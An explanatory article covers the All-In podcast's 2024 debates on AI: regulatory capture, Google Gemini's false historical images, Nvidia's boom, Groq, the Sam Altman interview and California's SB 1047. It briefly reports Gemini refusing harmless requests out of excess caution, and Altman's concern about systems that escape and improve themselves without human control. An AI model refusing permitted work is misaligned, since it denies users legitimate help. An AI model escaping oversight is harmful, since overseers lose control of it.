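# The All-In Podcast on AI in 2024: Google Gemini, SB 1047 and the Trump campaign

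## The four hosts and their views on AI before 2024

All-In is an American podcast on business, technology and politics hosted by the investors and entrepreneurs Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. They started it in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and recorded the first episodes remotely. During 2024 they argued about Google's Gemini model, a California bill on AI safety and Nvidia's share price, while the show drew close to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Trump later made Sacks his "AI and crypto czar". *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) traces the president's alliance with Silicon Valley to the support of podcasting venture capitalists. The hosts had already made most of their 2024 arguments about regulation on the show in the spring of 2023, when they disagreed with one another.

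### The show and its audience

A new episode comes out roughly every week; All-In (2023) lists episodes for May 12, 19 and 26, 2023. The hosts discuss the news in timed segments, sometimes with a guest. The Apple Podcasts description of *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* lists its subjects as "all things economic, tech, political, social & poker". One episode in May 2023 covered AI regulation, Twitter's new chief executive, a drug-company merger, Apple's headset, the housing market and street crime.

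The show first drew an audience of founders and investors. In June 2026 Axios (2026) reported that it had "hundreds of thousands" of listeners and that Palihapitiya's opinions were influential in the White House. By then the YouTube channel had more than a million subscribers. Both figures date from after the 2024 campaign brought the show more attention, so they are only a rough guide to its audience that year. The hosts have also run an annual conference, the All-In Summit, since 2022. The first was held in Miami Beach for about 700 people, whom the organisers chose from applicants.

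### What the hosts do and what they own

Palihapitiya, who was born in Sri Lanka, was a senior executive at Facebook before he founded the investment firm Social Capital in 2011. He has invested in technology and health companies. By April 2023, AI had begun to change his view of investing. All-In Predictions' *E124* (2025) reproduces his remarks that his fourth fund had been $1 billion, but that the right amount for the next three or four years might be $50 million, because software agents would let very small teams build what used to require large ones.

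Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days, founded the workplace-software company Yammer and co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Of the four hosts, he has the clearest financial interest in AI. Craft invested an undisclosed amount in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Fortune (2024) article that reported the investment also quoted Sacks attacking OpenAI, one of xAI's main rivals, on the podcast. Musk announced xAI only in July 2023, so the stake is more relevant to what Sacks said in 2024 than to his first comments on regulation. After he entered government, five New York Times reporters examined hundreds of his investments and concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from the job. Sacks denied it, and several technology executives took his side, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2025).

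Friedberg founded The Climate Corporation, an agricultural-technology company that Monsanto bought for $1.1 billion in 2013. He now runs The Production Board, a holding company for businesses in food, farming and the life sciences. These businesses are in different industries from the companies that build AI models.

Calacanis co-founded the blog company Weblogs, Inc., which AOL bought, and then became an angel investor, putting his own money into companies at their very start. At least one host already knew Altman personally. In All-In's 2024 interview *In conversation with Sam Altman*, the host who opens the conversation recalls meeting him almost 20 years earlier. Both had been in the first group of "scouts", who made small early investments for the venture firm Sequoia Capital. The transcript does not label the speaker, but the context points to Calacanis.

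Investors in young companies have a reason to dislike rules that are expensive for newcomers. This is relevant when a venture capitalist opposes regulation, but it predicts their views less well than one might expect. Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, argued harder for a regulator in 2023 than any of the other hosts.

### Some terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Training* sets those numbers by running enormous amounts of text or other data through specialised chips. *Inference* means running the finished model to answer a request. A developer pays the large cost of training before the model has any customers, while the cost of inference grows with use.

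A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. In the spring of 2023, the main example was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI did not release the model's weights, and customers used it through the company's servers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The hosts usually say "open source", a looser term borrowed from ordinary software. Examples mentioned on the show in May 2023 were Facebook's LLaMA and a model from the startup MosaicML, which drew attention for performing well at a low cost.

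A government can order a company to change or withdraw a model that sits on the company's servers, but it has no comparable way to recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

### The argument on the show, April and May 2023

The hosts had their first long dispute about AI regulation on 14 April 2023, after the release of AutoGPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models break a job into tasks and work through them without a person prompting each step. Someone had also made a tongue-in-cheek version, ChaosGPT, and given it the goal of destroying humanity.

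Palihapitiya wanted a body modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it. Under such a system, an AI developer would test its model, submit the results and wait for a decision before commercial release. Summify's *E124* records him drawing parallels with medicine and aviation. Part of his argument was that breakthroughs that once took years now came in days or weeks. He did not expect AI to match people in everything soon, and in the same episode he said agents were decades away from being able to replace good human judgment.

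Sacks thought it was too soon to regulate AI. "We don't even know what to regulate," he said, according to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E124* (2023). Friedberg objected that people can write software anywhere in the world, so an American approval process would bind American developers and few others. The hosts also discussed compromises. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft might have to run models in a sandbox, a sealed environment where a program can do no outside damage, or developers might police themselves through their own safety teams.

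Summify and All-In Podcast Summary are both machine-made. They give the same positions for Palihapitiya, Sacks and Friedberg, which is some reassurance, but the exact wording of the quotations is less certain. The evidence for Palihapitiya's view is better because he published an essay, *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, in the technology news site The Information on 9 May. He wrote that regulation is "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism" and that expert oversight has helped industries grow even when it arrived late or worked badly at first. He therefore presented regulation as good for business in the long run as well as for safety.

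A week later, on 16 May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He proposed a new federal agency that would license the training of powerful models. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release and independent experts to audit them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has reproduced the passage on tests and audits.

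The hosts discussed this three days later. They spent about 37 minutes on the subject, according to the running order in All-In (2023), whose headings describe Altman as "playing chess with regulators". Sacks said that Altman had gone "straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture", according to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E129* (2023). Palihapitiya again favoured thoughtful oversight. He was struck that Silicon Valley was, for once, more cautious about a technology than Wall Street.

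Friedberg developed his point from April, arguing that models were getting smaller and more widespread and would soon run on people's own devices. All-In Predictions' *E129* (2025) attributes to him the forecast that within five or ten years regulators would have no workable way to check which models were running on which machines. Summify's *E129* includes a comparison from the same discussion, by a host it doesn't name, of auditing open models to auditing every upgrade to Linux, the free operating system that countless people modify. The episode also included the argument that existing law already covers crimes people commit with AI. Neither summary attributes a position on licensing to Calacanis.

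### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Sacks's charge against Altman was short, but the reasoning behind it has several steps.

1. The company in the lead asks the government for a licensing system. It already has lawyers, a safety team and the ear of the senators, so it helps to decide what the licence will require.
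2. Getting a licence costs money, and much of the cost is the same for everyone. Suppose that tests, audits and legal work come to $2 million. That is 0.2% of a $1 billion budget and 40% of a $5 million one.
3. Open-weight projects are worse off still. Many have no revenue from which to pay, and once the weights are public nobody can promise a regulator that modified copies will go on passing the tests.
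4. Fewer newcomers reach the market, and the leading companies keep their customers without having to build a better product.

Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, saw the same danger as Sacks. He warned at the hearing that a few big companies could afford to comply with a mass of complicated new rules and so shield themselves from startups. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* reported his warning alongside Altman's view that very few companies could afford to train such models anyway. Altman saw this as an advantage because the agency would have only a few firms to watch.

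The argument depends on the threshold at which a licence is required. If only training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars need one, a ten-person startup never will, and the second step of the argument fails. If the threshold is low, or stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, the requirement eventually covers firms it was not originally meant for. According to Fortune (2023), Altman said that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source efforts, but added, "We still need them to comply with things." The second part of the remark worried his critics.

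The leading companies' statements about open models gave those critics more support. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued in September 2023 that incumbents were spreading "a negative open-source message" in Washington because open source was their biggest threat, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, had said that sharing the most powerful models was unwise and that safety would become the main reason for keeping them closed. He also conceded that competition was, for the moment, a more salient reason than safety. His concession is evidence of a commercial motive for secrecy, but it does not show that the licensing proposal had the same motive, since a company can sincerely fear a technology while profiting from rules against it.

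Sacks later made a version of the argument that did not depend on a selfish motive. Speaking on the podcast in March 2026 about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, he allowed that it might favour licensing for ideological reasons. He still called the policy a form of regulatory capture, because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome" (quoted by MRC Free Speech America, 2026, a conservative campaign site). This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require knowing Altman's motives. But it also stretches the term, since almost any costly safety rule favours large firms to some degree, including the rules for medicines and aircraft that Palihapitiya admired. Calling a rule "capture" therefore does not settle whether the safety it provides is worth the lost competition.

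Altman's later conduct fits poorly with the original charge that OpenAI wanted licences mainly as a barrier against rivals. At a Senate hearing in 2025, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to a summary reproduced in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* by the blogger thezvi. A company trying to keep out rivals would have had good reason to keep asking for licences. OpenAI may have come to see the rules as a burden on itself, or Altman may have been adjusting to a new administration.

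The two objections that the hosts raised in May 2023 are also in some tension. Sacks's objection depends on licensing working well enough to keep competitors out, while Friedberg's depends on it failing because open models would be running everywhere, beyond a regulator's reach. Both can be true only if the rules restrain registered companies but not anonymous users who have downloaded a model. In that case, licensing would burden startups and do little about the most determined misuse. Palihapitiya's proposal was strongest for large commercial releases, where a regulator can find the developer and stop the sale.

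Congress passed no licensing law in 2023. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety-test results to the federal government. It also directed agencies to draft testing standards, but it created no licence of the kind Altman had proposed. By December 2024 Trump was planning to scale the order back (Fortune, 2024).

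## February and March: Google Gemini's images and Nvidia's earnings

In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to Gemini, its chatbot and rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Within three weeks users were sharing Gemini pictures that were plainly false. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, lists requests for Vikings, Nazis and the Pope that produced images of women or people of colour. Summify's *E168* adds two examples from the podcast, a Black George Washington and an Asian version of Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Sometimes Gemini would not depict any white people. The criticism then spread to its written answers, one of which equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's.

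Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* and Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. All-In released episode 167 the next day and called the affair "Google's woke AI disaster". Critics use "woke AI" to describe systems whose outputs they think lean towards progressive views on race, sex and politics, and a federal order targeted "woke AI" in 2025. The hosts returned to Google in episode 168 on 1 March. The two episodes spent about 50 minutes on the subject, according to the running orders in All-In (2024) and Metacast's *E168* (2024).

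### Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. He said the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which produced the false historical pictures. Separately, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

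Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent staff a memo on 27 February, which Albergotti reproduces in full. He wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, better launch processes and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product misbehave. He did not describe the technical cause of the problem.

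### How such a fault arises

An image model learns from captioned pictures. If most pictures captioned "doctor" show white men, most of the doctors it draws will be white men too. Albergotti notes that image tools from OpenAI and others had already been criticized for showing mostly white people in professional roles and Black people in stereotypical ones. This bias explains why Google wanted a correction, but it doesn't explain the false pictures of Vikings. Pictures of Vikings overwhelmingly show white people, so a model trained on them would have drawn Vikings accurately without the correction. Google's correction produced the false pictures.

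A developer can make that correction by tuning the model with human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model's parameters so that its outputs score well with the second. Suppose reviewers prefer ethnically varied groups in images of football players or people walking dogs, and no test request is for a German soldier of 1943. The model then learns to vary people's ethnicity in general, because the feedback included no exceptions. Similarly, if reviewers reward refusals on sensitive subjects, the model can become too cautious and treat ordinary requests as sensitive.

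The other common method leaves the image model's parameters unchanged and uses separate software to rewrite the user's request before the model receives it. For example, "a Viking" becomes "a Viking, diverse ethnicities". Such a rule is easy to add and applies to every request, including those for images of medieval Scandinavia, unless someone writes an exception.

Google's account supports the view that the fault was in the correction, and it mentions neither training data nor text added to prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google "tuned" the feature, which ran on top of a separate image model, Imagen 2. Michigan Public (2024) reported this as "fine-tuning", which normally means changing a model's parameters, but a company might also use "tuned" to describe adjusting hidden instructions. Shortform (2024), a summary of episode 167, provides some evidence for hidden instructions, because it records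 that Gemini inserted the word "diverse" when nobody had asked for it. But a chatbot could also have learned that habit from feedback. The public evidence does not show which method Google used, or whether it used both.

### What the hosts blamed

All-In published episode 167 on the same day as Raghavan's post, but the episode's reference list doesn't link to the post. The list does include Google's AI principles and an encyclopedia article on human feedback, so the hosts were looking at roughly the right subjects. The main source for which host said what is Shortform's summary, so the attributions are less certain than the arguments.

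Sacks blamed ideology. According to Shortform, he said Google's training methods put too much weight on diversity. The discussion also raised the fear that Google would fix the visible errors without changing the beliefs behind them, which would make later biases harder to detect. Calacanis focused on the chatbot's vague answers to political questions, while Friedberg was more interested in changes to search. A traditional search engine returns links for the reader to judge, but a chatbot gives one answer, so Google now has to make editorial decisions it used to leave to others.

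The episode also criticized Google's published AI principles, the first of which is to be "socially beneficial". Summify's *E167* describes a debate over whether that aim had displaced accuracy. The order of the principles gives the complaint some support, but their text gives it less, because Google's original 2018 explanation of the first principle includes a commitment to making high-quality and accurate information available. Nothing in Raghavan's account suggests that engineers deliberately chose socially beneficial images over accurate ones.

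Sacks was right that the fault came from a deliberate choice about diversity, but the evidence for a wider political project is much weaker. The pictures themselves suggest that Google's staff did not want these results, since showing Black people in Nazi uniform serves no progressive aim. Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor, concluded that nobody at Google had set out to produce such images and that an attempt to reduce bias had gone wrong. He also wrote that the controversy "isn't really about bias", which is harder to accept because Pichai wrote in his own memo that the responses had shown bias. Google's staff did decide that variety was worth engineering for, which was a judgement about values, although it had an ordinary commercial reason behind it.

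In episode 168 the hosts then asked whether Pichai should lose his job. All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E168* (2024) reports the claim that "DEI commissars" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) sat in on meetings and discouraged honest feedback. According to Summify, engineers were afraid to raise concerns about the product in case colleagues labelled them. Palihapitiya also criticised human-resources departments in general, and said that his own companies do without them. The references that fit this part of the episode are a share-price page and five posts on X, including one from the news site Pirate Wires and one from the investor Marc Andreessen. The claims about Google may be accurate, but they come from critics and unnamed insiders, and neither Raghavan nor Pichai confirmed them.

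The lack of testing is better evidence of weak management. In remarks that Fortune (2024) reported on 4 March, Brin said that the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing". A list of twenty historical prompts would have exposed the problem in an afternoon, and several of Pichai's promised changes concern how Google tests and launches products. Recall's *E167* (2024) also records the argument that Google had rushed Gemini out after being criticised for moving slowly. Albergotti agreed that the race in generative AI had forced the company to speed up. This does not fit well with the claim that HR had brought Google to a standstill, although a company can hesitate for years and then rush a launch.

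The hosts' proposed remedies included citations, arguments on both sides of a question, and settings that let users choose how the model filters information. One host, whom the summaries do not name, wanted Google to spend heavily on licensing training data to make its answers more accurate. Citations and user settings suit disputed questions, such as the political ones Calacanis had tried. Neither these nor better data would have helped much with the Viking images, because there was a right answer and the model had most likely seen it many times in training.

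In episode 168, Friedberg thought investors cared more about Google's ability to compete in AI than about its diversity policies. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, had fallen about 5% in a week, and Fortune put the loss at $90 billion. According to All-In Podcast Summary, the stock traded at 17 times expected 2025 earnings, a lower multiple than those of the other big technology companies, even though Google was still growing. The low price suggests that investors were already worried before the Gemini images. Recall's *E168* (2024) attributes this to Google's 92% share of the search market, which meant that almost any change in how people look things up could only lose it customers.

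The threat was real, but the more alarming forecasts did not come true in 2024. In February the hosts had asked whether Google could save itself. In December, with Pichai still chief executive, All-In ran a segment titled "Google's AI turnaround", according to Speak AI's *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google’s AI comeback*.

### Nvidia's quarter and the case for the boom

Episode 167 opened with Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use for training and inference. Its graphics processing units, or GPUs, were made for video games but suit AI because they do many calculations at once. NVIDIA's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* gives revenue of $22.1 billion for the quarter, up 265% from about $6 billion a year before. Data-center revenue rose 409%, and more than half of it came from large cloud providers. Nvidia's shares rose 15% in a day, adding about $250 billion to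 the company's value, according to All-In Podcast Summary's *All-In E167* (2024).

The hosts argued that the boom would last, starting with the spending power of Nvidia's customers. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta had enormous cash reserves, and competition regulators were making it hard to spend them on acquisitions, so building data centers was an attractive alternative. Developers had also written their programs for Nvidia's chips on its software platform, CUDA, which made switching to a competitor expensive. Nvidia's sales understated demand because it could not make chips fast enough. The discussion also appears to have included a prediction that the wave of AI development would last at least a decade and serve both consumers and businesses.

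Accounting also made the spending easier. A company that buys data center chips records a capital expense and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. If it spends $10 billion on chips with a five-year life, its profits fall by only $2 billion in the first year. This explains fairly well why the spending did not alarm shareholders in 2024, but the effect is temporary. If the company spends $10 billion every year, the annual charge reaches the full $10 billion in the fifth year, and by then the chips need to be earning money.

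That was the weak point in the bullish case. Recall's summary says that demand came from a few rich companies rather than from AI products already in wide use. Competition was another risk. Nvidia kept 76 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, and Summify notes that the hosts brought up the saying "Your margin is my opportunity", usually credited to Jeff Bezos of Amazon. High profits give other companies a reason to make a cheaper chip, and some of the most likely competitors were Nvidia's largest customers.

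The hosts compared Nvidia with the equipment suppliers of the early internet, whose shares investors bought at very high prices. Cheaper machines eventually replaced the expensive servers of that period, and much of the lasting value went to newer businesses that used the network, such as PayPal. The standard example of a supplier is Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic. Its shares fell by more than 80% after March 2000, though the internet kept growing and Cisco stayed in business. The comparison is therefore a warning more about the price of Nvidia's shares than about the usefulness of AI.

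The episode's running order describes this as a question of "terminal value", the part of a company's worth that comes from the years after an analyst's detailed forecast ends. A common formula divides the first cash flow after the forecast by the discount rate minus the long-run growth rate. At a discount rate of 10%, the terminal value is 16.7 times that cash flow if long-run growth is 4%, and 10 times if there is no growth. An investor who stops expecting that growth can cut this part of the valuation by 40% without changing any forecast for next year, so a supplier's shares can collapse while its sales are still rising.

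### Groq's chips

The hosts then turned to a possible competitor, Groq, a chip startup with no connection to Musk's chatbot Grok. Groq had suddenly become popular after people shared demonstrations of how fast its system answered. Palihapitiya had a stake in the company through his firm Social Capital, one of its first investors.

Groq's "language processing unit", or LPU, is for inference only. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. A GPU can do many calculations in parallel, but at each step it has to fetch the model's parameters from separate memory, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, used many smaller processing units, with software that schedules their work in advance. The LPU keeps the parameters in memory on the chip itself, so they arrive much faster. But each chip holds very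 little, so running a large model takes hundreds of them.

Palihapitiya said that Groq had gone from no customers to 3,000 in a few days. A week later, according to Recall, the show put Groq's waiting list at almost 10,000 developers. Joining a waiting list is free, so these figures measured curiosity better than sales. NotesCast's *E167* (2024) values the company at around $1 billion and ties its prospects to whether it could produce enough chips. The running order of *E169* lists another Groq update, with the company's Sunny Madra as a guest. All-In therefore covered Groq, in which one of its hosts had a stake, three weeks in a row.

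Palihapitiya's argument still turned out well. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross and Madra, in a deal that CNBC reported at about $20 billion. The price suggests that Nvidia saw value in specialised inference chips. But Groq did not displace Nvidia, which could afford to buy what it needed from a challenger.

### The $600 billion question

Doubts about data-center spending grew over the spring. In May the hosts discussed another strong quarter for Nvidia under a heading that said the company "faces a trillion-dollar problem", according to LanguaTalk's *Scarlett Johansson vs OpenAI, Nvidia's trillion-dollar problem*. A July episode cited "AI's $600B Question", a June essay in which David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, estimated how much revenue AI would need to generate to justify companies' spending on chips.

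Cahn started with Nvidia's expected sales at the end of 2024, about $150 billion a year. Chips are roughly half the cost of a data center, with buildings, power and other equipment making up the rest, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion. The companies that rent out or build on this computing power also need a profit margin, so he assumed they would spend half their revenue on computing and doubled the figure again to $600 billion. OpenAI, the best-known seller of AI, was then taking in about $3.4 billion a year.

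The $600 billion result is sensitive to the margin. If computing took 70% of revenue instead of half, the result would be about $430 billion. The $600 billion is also what one year's equipment must earn over its whole life, or $150 billion a year for chips that last four years. But if companies buy at the same rate every year, by the fourth year they will have four years' worth of equipment running, which together must earn $600 billion a year.

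Cahn's starting figure held up. AIwire's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for 4th Quarter and Fiscal 2025* (2025) gives $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, or about $157 billion a year. Growth then sped up. Summify's summary of an August 2026 All-In episode puts quarterly revenue at $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, and Xinhua reported $115.8 billion in November. The table applies Cahn's method to each quarter using all of Nvidia's revenue. That includes a small share from gaming and other businesses, so the results are slightly high.

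| Quarter reported | Nvidia's revenue | Annual rate | With buildings and power | AI revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $22.1 billion | $88 billion | $177 billion | $354 billion |
| February 2025 | $39.3 billion | $157 billion | $314 billion | $629 billion |
| August 2026 | $96.2 billion | $385 billion | $770 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| November 2026 | $115.8 billion | $463 billion | $926 billion | $1.9 trillion |

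Nvidia's revenue in the November 2026 quarter was more than five times that of the quarter the hosts discussed, so anyone who took the doubts of February 2024 as a forecast that sales would soon fall was wrong. But AI products have to earn back what Nvidia's customers spend, so the revenue needed rose just as fast. Investors were uneasy about this by the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St., while Nvidia's revenue was still doubling year on year. Cisco's sales were also still growing when its shares began to fall in 2000, though the two-month drop in chip stocks is much smaller than Cisco's, and they could still recover.

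## April to September: open models, the Sam Altman interview and SB 1047

On 18 April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, an open-weight model, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta's chief executive said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg* that a third version, with 405 billion, was still in training. A year earlier the All-In hosts had discussed open models mainly as something regulators could not control. Now an open model competed with OpenAI's best product, and the hosts raised this with Sam Altman when he came on the show on 10 May.

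### The case for open weights

Palihapitiya told Altman that cost and slow responses were holding back popular AI applications. Open weights lower the cost because any company with suitable chips can sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In the spring of 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to GPT-4 Turbo and $30 for a million that the model wrote. Groq charged less than a dollar per million for either with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, though GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger model. Palihapitiya stood to gain from open models through his stake in Groq.

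He also argued that AI products were being copied quickly. A startup had shown Devin, a program that writes software on its own, and within weeks volunteers published OpenDevin, which he thought was almost as good. Sacks applied the same reasoning to the models, saying Llama 3 was "in the ballpark" of GPT-4. Calacanis reminded Altman that OpenAI's founders had thought AI too important for any one company to own.

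That last point fits Llama less well than it seems to, because Meta alone paid for the training and decided what to publish. According to Axios, Meta released the parameters but not all of the data and code needed to rebuild the model. Developers could keep the copies they had, but they depended on Meta for the next version. In June 2026 Palihapitiya himself told Axios that Meta had "fumbled" its chance to lead the open-weight field, and that Nvidia had understood the opportunity better.

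### What Altman said about OpenAI

The All-In Podcast's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman* numbers the speakers, but the hosts use each other's names often enough to identify who is speaking. Sacks asked how OpenAI could stay ahead of open source. Altman replied that the company was trying to make a useful layer of intelligence, with the model as one part, rather than "the smartest set of weights". He hoped to keep a good lead on the model too, but expected to keep customers as other businesses do, with a good product at a good price.

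OpenAI's lead soon looked small. Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in July, and in *Meta's radical plan for AI is Mark Zuckerberg's love letter*, Newton judged it roughly on par with rival models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI moved ahead again in September with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Altman had told Friedberg in May that current models lacked reasoning.

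Calacanis then asked why a company founded to be open had closed its models, and mentioned the cynical explanation, money. Altman answered that free ChatGPT had put the technology in people's hands. That fairly describes access but doesn't answer the question about control, because OpenAI can change or withdraw a free service whenever it likes. He also said he was sad that free users couldn't have GPT-4-level technology. Three days after the episode came out, OpenAI announced GPT-4o and made it available to free users.

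Palihapitiya asked how the industry could escape its dependence on Nvidia's output. Altman expected large gains from better algorithms, since making a model twice as efficient is like having twice as much computing power. He listed the other limits as chip factories, high-speed memory, building permits, construction and energy, which he called "a huge bottleneck". He said he did not know the source of the widely reported $7 trillion figure for his chip project, though he thought the world needed far more AI infrastructure than it was planning to build. He added that any chip or device company would belong to OpenAI and not to him personally, which Calacanis treated as the news of the interview.

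Altman also discussed jobs. He had helped to start a long study of universal basic income, regular cash payments to everyone, but he now wondered about "universal basic compute". Each person would receive a slice of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or give to cancer research. People with no use for their slice would sell it, so they would in effect receive a basic income that depended on the price of computing. If that price kept falling, a fixed amount of computing would sell for less each year. A fixed share of total capacity would keep its value better, and Altman's talk of owning "part of the productivity" suggests he meant a share.

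Altman said less about his firing in November 2023. The board had texted him the night before, then told him by phone that he was fired while he was in a Las Vegas hotel room. By the next morning some directors were discussing his return. Sacks asked whether directors from the nonprofit world had clashed with those from startups. Altman said he disagreed strongly with the board's decisions but had never doubted its members' integrity or their commitment to safety. He regretted not owning shares in OpenAI, because people found it hard to believe that he did not want more money. When it fired him, the board had accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it, but none of the hosts raised the accusation. Calacanis came closest when he suggested that directors had distrusted Altman's outside deals, and Altman explained in reply which projects belonged to OpenAI.

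### The exchange about regulation

Palihapitiya asked what people meant by regulating AI, and Friedberg asked about California's proposals. Altman said that most of what he had seen from California concerned him, and that he generally feared each state making its own rules. He said that people who wanted regulation did not agree on what it meant. Some would ban AI altogether, some would forbid open source and others would require it.

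Altman proposed an international agency to oversee the most powerful AI systems. He expected AI to become capable of significant global harm within years, not decades, and compared the oversight he wanted to that for nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. The agency would check, for example, that a system would not escape and improve itself without human control.

Calacanis answered with the regulatory-capture argument, which he credited to the investor Bill Gurley. Altman said he would be fine with a rule that applied only to models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, and that such a rule would not burden startups. No developer was known to have a training computer that expensive in May 2024, so the rule would not have burdened OpenAI at first either.

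Friedberg objected that under California's bill and some federal proposals, the government would audit a model's code, parameters and weights, and a developer would need "their checkmark in order to deploy it". He added that none of the rules would make sense within 12 months. Altman agreed that there were "a lot of crazy proposals out there" and said this was why he preferred an agency, which can revise its tests, to detailed rules in a statute. He compared the right approach to certifying an aircraft, where inspectors test how it performs. Friedberg accepted the distinction between testing a model's output and inspecting its code and weights, but still feared that restrictions could bring on something like a dark age.

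Palihapitiya asked about Llama Guard, a separate model that Meta offered for filtering Llama's inputs and outputs. He did not mention the approval body, similar to the Food and Drug Administration, that he had wanted a year earlier. A company can protect its customers with Llama Guard, but someone who downloads Llama to do harm can leave the filter off. Altman said he was not worried that a model at GPT-4's level could cause a catastrophe. He looked for common ground in testing models that could improve themselves or design and deploy a biological weapon, whether or not anyone planned to use them that way.

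After Altman left, Palihapitiya predicted that OpenAI would be one of four major companies in AI. He thought the leading models would end up roughly the same and that the money would be in the software and services around them, much as Amazon earns money by hosting free software. Sacks was struck by Altman's interest in a personal assistant on the phone and in scientific discovery. Friedberg noted the disagreement over whether language models would develop into general intelligence. The hosts then moved on to their conference, a tequila bottle and the campus protests, without returning to regulation.

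### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the California bill, Senate Bill 1047, in February. On the day the interview came out, the bill was before the Senate's appropriations committee, which set a hearing for 16 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an early analysis, says the bill was meant to make developers of powerful models, and the companies that rent them computing power, adopt safeguards against "critical harms". The final text defined these as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting largely on its own, and other similarly serious harms.

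Lawmakers amended the bill repeatedly. The table compares the version of April, shortly before the interview, with the one they passed in August.

| | April 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, or expected performance to match | More than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The attorney general, with a Board of Frontier Models to set some of the rules |
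| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2026 |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |

The cost threshold protected small firms better than the computation threshold alone, and so addressed the concern about cheaper computing in the capture argument. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. If that price halved, the same run would cost about $69 million and the law would no longer apply to it.

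Altman's thresholds were higher than the bill's, but the gap was smaller than it looks, because his were based on the cost of the whole computer and the bill's on the cost of a single training run. If a $10 billion computer lasts four years and spends three months on one model, that model's share of the cost is about $625 million, or six times California's threshold. With a $100 billion computer, the share is more than sixty times the threshold.

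The final text required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, write a safety and security plan, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and they could not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of one. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

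### Checking the claims on the show

Friedberg's account of the audits was wrong. As it stood on 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had developers assess their own models and did not require officials to inspect a model's weights or approve its release. Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes the central step in the early version, a "positive safety determination", as the developer's own reasonable belief that its model neither had nor came close to having a hazardous capability. A developer that could not reach that conclusion had to take precautions and certify its compliance each year. Lawmakers later added audits by private auditors, who would check whether the company had met its duties under the law.

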